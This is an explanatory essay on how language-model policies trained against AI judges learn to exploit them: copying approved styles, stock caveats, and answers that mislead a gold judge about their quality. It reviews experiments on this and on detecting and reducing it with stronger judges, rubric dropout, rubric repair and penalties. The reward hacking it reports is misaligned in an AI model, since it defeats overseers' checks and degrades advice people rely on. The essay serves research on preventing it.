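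The formula gives the best achievable quality, which stays flat once K exceeds ln M and does not fall. In the theory, an ideal proxy gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so further optimization neither helps nor harms. Real proxies often give high scores to unfamiliar answers, which a policy can exploit.

The law applies only by analogy to a judge with five approved answers in its prompt. Five examples do not mean M = 5, because approved answers are not comparisons and a language model already knows a good deal about advice before it reads them. Still, the analogy suggests that a handful of examples adds little information about what makes advice good, and that heavy optimization will soon exhaust that information.

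Some experiments are consistent with this. Ye and Benton's policies over-optimized sooner against judges with a few fixed examples than against judges with rubrics. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues delayed the decline by refining rubrics with several diverse, strong pairs of answers instead of one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns software agents that improve themselves, reports that tuning a judge fitted it to the ten cases used rather than to human judgment in general.

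### When the reference judge shares the taste

All these curves depend on a gold judge that the policy can't fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with modern language models and found a case where the gold judge failed. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges.

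Policies trained with ordinary judges, which gave a score without reasoning first, showed the familiar pattern of overoptimization. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then dropped sharply. A larger judge delayed the drop and raised the peak gold score, but even one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the drop. It also occurred with a KL penalty at each of four strengths, and with rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

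The other judges reasoned in writing before scoring. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions earned nearly perfect scores from their training judge and very high scores from the gold judge, partly by writing answers that misled the gold judge about their quality. One of these policies also did very well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so a developer who added that check would have seen more apparent evidence of success.

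How these judges learned to reason probably matters. The researchers had first trained them to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and trained the judges only with reinforcement learning, the gold scores of the resulting policies fell again. Skipping it had little effect on how well the smaller judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand (85.1 against 85.9 out of 100). A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also learns to make the same errors, so responses that get undeserved high scores from one get them from the other too. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly.

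A reference judge that shares the training judge's biases can miss style copying. If both overrate sympathetic openings, both scores will rise as the policy learns to write them, and the developer will see what looks like steady improvement.

More analysis of the scores can't solve this. Suppose three judges all give the copied reply to the nurse 8 and the plain one 6. The copied reply may really be 2 points better, or it may be 1 point worse, with each judge overrating its style by 3 points. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, since disagreement between judges reveals only other errors.

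AI judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. At that correlation, averaging all nine is about as reliable as averaging 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Picking the strongest model as the reference doesn't avoid the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI.

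A reference judge can help only if there is reason to think its errors differ from the training judge's. In mathematics, a program that checks the answer meets this condition. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended questions, including requests for moral advice, the choice of reference could therefore determine whether a policy appeared to improve or decline.

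### Stalling without a fall

Style copying fits the general pattern of reward-model overoptimization in that optimization finds whatever raises the score most easily. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimizer learned to imitate wording the judge favored because this was easier than becoming more precise, even though nothing had directed it toward the judge's sensitivity to keywords.

Copying a style can also require little KL divergence. If a policy already opens 30% of its answers with sympathy, opening all of them that way requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. In the worked example, quality peaked at a KL divergence of 4. A policy could therefore copy the style completely while its quality was still rising, and a low KL divergence would be no evidence against copying.

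A tight KL limit might encourage style copying. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted the reward implied by the trained policy's probabilities. The link was stronger in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to change relies more on simple features. This hypothesis is based on length alone, but it may also apply to stock openings, which are also very simple features.

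The main difference is that style copying need not make quality fall. Once every answer includes a stock caveat, the policy can't earn any more reward from it. If the caveat replaces a sentence of useful advice, quality drops once and then stays level. If it replaces nothing useful, quality may keep rising for other reasons. Features that a policy can keep exaggerating, such as length or emphasis, are more likely to make quality rise and then fall.

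In the closest experiments on tone and moral argument, quality mostly stalled or fell slightly. CHERRL's tone bias erased nearly all the gain from training on medical questions, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that moral judgment stalled and accuracy on fables fell slightly. A developer who planned to stop training when quality peaked might find no clear peak in either case.

An average can hide a real fall in quality on a few prompts. Suppose 2 of every 100 prompts resemble the case of the drunk nurse, with a decisive fact that a stock reply ignores. Training lowers the quality of the policy's advice on those two from 8 to 3, but improves its other answers by 0.2 points because their form becomes kinder and clearer. The average rises by about 0.1 points. The curve would therefore rise even if a perfect gold judge scored every answer, while the advice on the two prompts that most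 needed judgment became dangerous.

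## How can developers catch and reduce the copying during training?

A judge's score rises whether the policy is learning to give better advice or just to sound like the approved answers, so developers need another check during training. One option is to have stronger judges review what the policy has recently begun to earn credit for and decide whether it deserves that credit.

### Checking new credit with stronger judges

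Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) quantified this check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in two runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged them in two others. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers without affecting training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

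Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts and listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credit that all three reject / weight of all new credit

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credit excludes mistakes the judge already made when grading the untrained policy. A criterion that even one panel model accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

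| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the policy was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit by the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. In medicine, they also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The stronger judge helped a great deal, but its remaining 15 to 28% is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B matched medical and science experts about as well as the panel did on separate answers that the experts had graded, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved.

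The researchers also had language models sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never said, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges. The copied reply to the nurse could earn credit in any of these ways. For example, a judge checking whether it "tells the nurse to report her colleague at once" might give credit for the advice to report despite the week's delay.

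### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how likely the same policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric:

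gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap of zero means the policy is as likely to write the same text without the rubric as with it.

The measure works because the policy can already write good answers when it sees the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training against GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The gap shrinks as long as training moves the policy toward those better answers, and it stalls or widens again when the policy starts exploiting the judge.

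Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared stopping rules for the three policy sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini in medicine. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% in the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

The gap may be less useful for a judge with approved examples. If a developer put the examples in the policy's prompt in place of the rubric, the policy would probably imitate their style. The gap would then shrink as the policy learned to write in that style without the examples, so copying would look like progress. A developer would do better to use written criteria about moral substance, such as which facts should change the advice.

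### When the rubric itself rewards boilerplate

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. (The paper's majority-vote counts, which exclude ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.)

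The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated them more complete (5.63, up from 4.56), but less accurate (4.00, down from 4.85) and far less concise (2.80, down from 5.71). In the comparison without a rubric, the models were instructed to consider conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list containing errors, so the instructions were not neutral. Different instructions might have favored the original less often, but the fall in accuracy would still matter.

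One explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. For instance, a criterion might reward an answer for recommending a doctor. A policy can meet it by ending every answer with the same sentence, whether or not the patient needs a doctor.

During training, the share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category, while the panel's safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61. The answers also violated prohibitions more often, such as the one against inventing eligibility rules. These are correlations from a single run, so they don't prove that the balance of the rubric caused the decline. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the same policy's safety rating didn't fall and its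 overall rating fell much less.

A rubric for moral advice could have the same weakness. The copied reply to the nurse would pass an item such as "notes that hospital policies differ". A better item would give credit for the caveat only if the hospital's policy could change what she should do. The rubric could also forbid advising her to wait while a colleague who may be drunk gives out medicines. But Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

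### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

If the same criterion rewards a stock phrase at every training step, a model can reliably earn reward by using it. *Rubric Dropout* makes this less reliable by ignoring a different random part of the rubric at each step, usually about 30% or 50% of the criteria. At least three criteria always remain, and all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, and the software leaves the dropped ones out of the total, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

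Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 4 because it is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. With half of the criteria hidden at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick much noisier than the reward for being better on several criteria. The paper offers this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

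Dropout doesn't remove the incentive, however. If eight answers differ only in a caveat, hiding the caveat's criterion makes all their scores equal, and the policy learns nothing from them in that step. When the criterion returns, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives answers with the caveat their full advantage of +1.62 again. Dropout also can't help if the judge scores kind-sounding answers higher on every criterion.

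The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's average score for the largest model late in training, on questions outside the training set.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

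Dropout helped mostly by making scores fall less after their peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria hidden. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer.

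Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If four such criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, all four are hidden together only one time in 16. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. In the main comparisons, it raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The gains in medicine are less certain than those in science. The researchers repeated one medicine setting, in which they trained the 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary dropout of about half the criteria. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. Training without dropout scored 23.2%, so one dropout run scored 3 points higher and the other scored about the same. Block Dropout also scored lower than ordinary dropout in the earlier pair of runs at that setting. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but it also comes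 from single runs.

### Would rotating the approved examples work?

Developers could apply the same idea to approved examples by showing the judge a different selection at each step, again using one selection for all answers to the same prompt. They would need a larger collection of approved answers but no additional judge calls.

*Rubric Dropout* tests criteria rather than examples. Shan and Shao suggest training against several plausible versions of a rubric, but say the idea still needs validation. Earlier results on related methods are mixed. In Constitutional AI, drawing a random principle for each comparison made the preference model more robust. Ye and Benton averaged scores from three versions of their judge's prompt at every step, but their policies still soon over-optimized against judges given the same few examples for every story.

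Rotation could help only if the approved answers differ in style. Suppose a collection contains eight answers, four of which open with sympathy, and the judge sees three at random. In 93% of selections, it would see at least one sympathetic opening. If six of the eight open that way, every selection would include one. A developer could instead follow Block Dropout and sort the examples by style, so that the judge sees only sympathetic answers at some steps and only blunt ones at others. Sound judgment would then match the examples at every step, but neither style would.

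### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, that starts with a rubric a language model wrote for a particular question. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect. A verifier, acting as the judge, grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.

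When the attack succeeds, another model revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

The copied reply would be a good attack on a weak rubric for the second nurse's question, because it could meet every item. The quality judge should flag that the reply lets a nurse who seems drunk keep working for a week. The repaired rubric might then require the answer to say that someone in charge must be involved before the colleague gives out more medicines.

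Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was better. Judges using the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described a possible defect instead of writing a flawed answer. Writing the answer matters because it lets the verifier and the quality judge check whether the weakness exists.

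The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, and it kept its lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting. This is only indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking, because the researchers did not track undeserved credit during training. GPT-4.1 judged the results and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training scores, so the two may share some preferences.

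The method requires several rounds of model calls for each question, but only once, before training. The quality judge's mistakes can also end up in the rubric, especially when reasonable people disagree. If the quality judge required an immediate report for every late painkiller, the repaired rubric would penalize nurses who preferred to speak to the colleague first. Developers could avoid this by using the method only on cases with a clear failure, such as the drunk nurse. They could also attack a judge that uses approved examples and add the successful attacks to its prompt as bad examples.

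### Stopping early and asking experts again

Developers can stop training early without changing the judge, but they have to know when to stop. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising, so it could not be used to detect the decline. A reference judge can detect it, but the one in *Rubric Dropout* costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, and the researchers ran it only every 20 steps.

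Stopping training early is a weak defense against copied style, because a model can adopt a stock opening long before its overall quality peaks. In medicine, the exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement.

Fresh expert feedback can correct errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Experts grade some of the policy's recent answers, developers use the grades to update the judge, and training continues. The results so far depend on how the judge uses the feedback. New examples in the prompt did little to restore Ye and Benton's judge, but refitting PARED's discriminator on recent answers largely stopped answers from getting longer. A 600-step run would need 1,200 expert grades at the rate Ye and Benton used to check for decline, which was 100 grades every 50 steps.

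Updating the judge can also change how it applies criteria that nobody meant to change. To detect this, Shan and Shao propose setting aside a varied collection of answers before training and having the judge score them again at intervals:

drift = 1 − correlation between the judge's current and original scores

If the rise were large, people would audit the judge or rewrite the rubric. Shan and Shao haven't tested the idea. It wouldn't work for a judge that never changes, because that judge would keep giving the old answers roughly the same scores while the policy learned to exploit it with new ones.

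### When a penalty moves the problem

A more direct remedy is to subtract points for the copied feature, but this can make another feature spread. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call the problem bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of a learned reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

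Researchers did four training runs at each of three values of λ, then tested the resulting policies on ordinary prompts and factual questions. The policies also gave a confidence level with each factual answer.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers (MMLU, multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

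The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but when the policy had to answer without options, it became less accurate and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence that the penalty did hidden damage than that it made the policy write much more confidently. The size of the damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

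Features of an answer tend to occur together, which is one reason a penalty can have side effects. Hedging takes words, for instance, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. In a simplified model that the paper uses for its proofs, features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Adding a penalty to one feature then changes the average of another by

−penalty × covariance of the two features / β

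The covariance measures how strongly the two features vary together in the starting policy's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If longer answers tend to hedge more, the covariance is positive and the length penalty reduces hedging, even though the reward for hedging hasn't changed.

GRPO can move the pressure in another way. Suppose eight answers give equally good advice. Two have a sympathetic opening, which earns 0.5 extra points from the judge, and two others have a closing caveat, which earns 0.05. A developer then subtracts 0.5 points for the opening. The advantages change as follows:

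| Answers | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two with the opening | +1.61 | −0.54 |
| Two with the caveat | −0.39 | +1.62 |
| Four with neither | −0.61 | −0.54 |

Before the penalty, training discourages the caveat because the opening gets a higher reward. After the penalty, the answers differ only in the caveat, so GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it had reinforced the opening. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, where the policy soon learned a new exploit after they blocked the first.

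Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose posters were in the wrong, according to other users. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty on moral advice might favor siding with the user. Their own training runs showed no clear change in sycophancy, but they measured whether the policy abandoned correct factual answers when a user objected, which is a different behavior.

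### Measuring what moved

Testing the corrected judge on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a penalty has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies that share the same judge, penalty and test set. Every score on the test set is identical in the four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet training leads to a different outcome in each:

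| True quality | Other style features stay the same | Another style feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

To tell these outcomes apart, the developer has to train one policy with the penalty and one without it, then compare their answers. Short training runs may be enough, or the developer can skip training and use each version of the judge to pick the best of several answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to confirm a successful correction. The same doubt therefore applies to fixes for the judge's sensitivity to wording or format, such as training reward models on paraphrases or using a simpler grading prompt like Su's.

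For a penalty on sympathetic openings, the comparison should include:

- **Other features of style.** The developer counts caveats, two-sided paragraphs, formatting, length and expressions of certainty, and checks how often the policy takes the user's side.
- **The quality of the advice.** The policy answers clear cases with and without the decisive fact. People grade the answers, or a reference judge does so with instructions that differ from the training judge's.
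- **Several strengths of penalty.** If a weaker penalty improves the advice and the full one doesn't, the full penalty went too far. If no strength helps, the openings may have been doing some good.
- **More than one starting model.** The same penalty can succeed with one model and cause substitution with another.

The measurements also have to compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that cut the average size of the overall correlation between length and score on one benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But within individual prompts, four of the five models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of those four this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favored long or short answers. GRPO compares answers to one prompt at a time, so a policy would have learned from the new bias.

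A developer who finds no change in these features can rule out substitution among them, but the model may have switched to features that weren't measured. Searching for phrases that have recently become more common, as the CHERRL agent does in training logs, could suggest other features to count.
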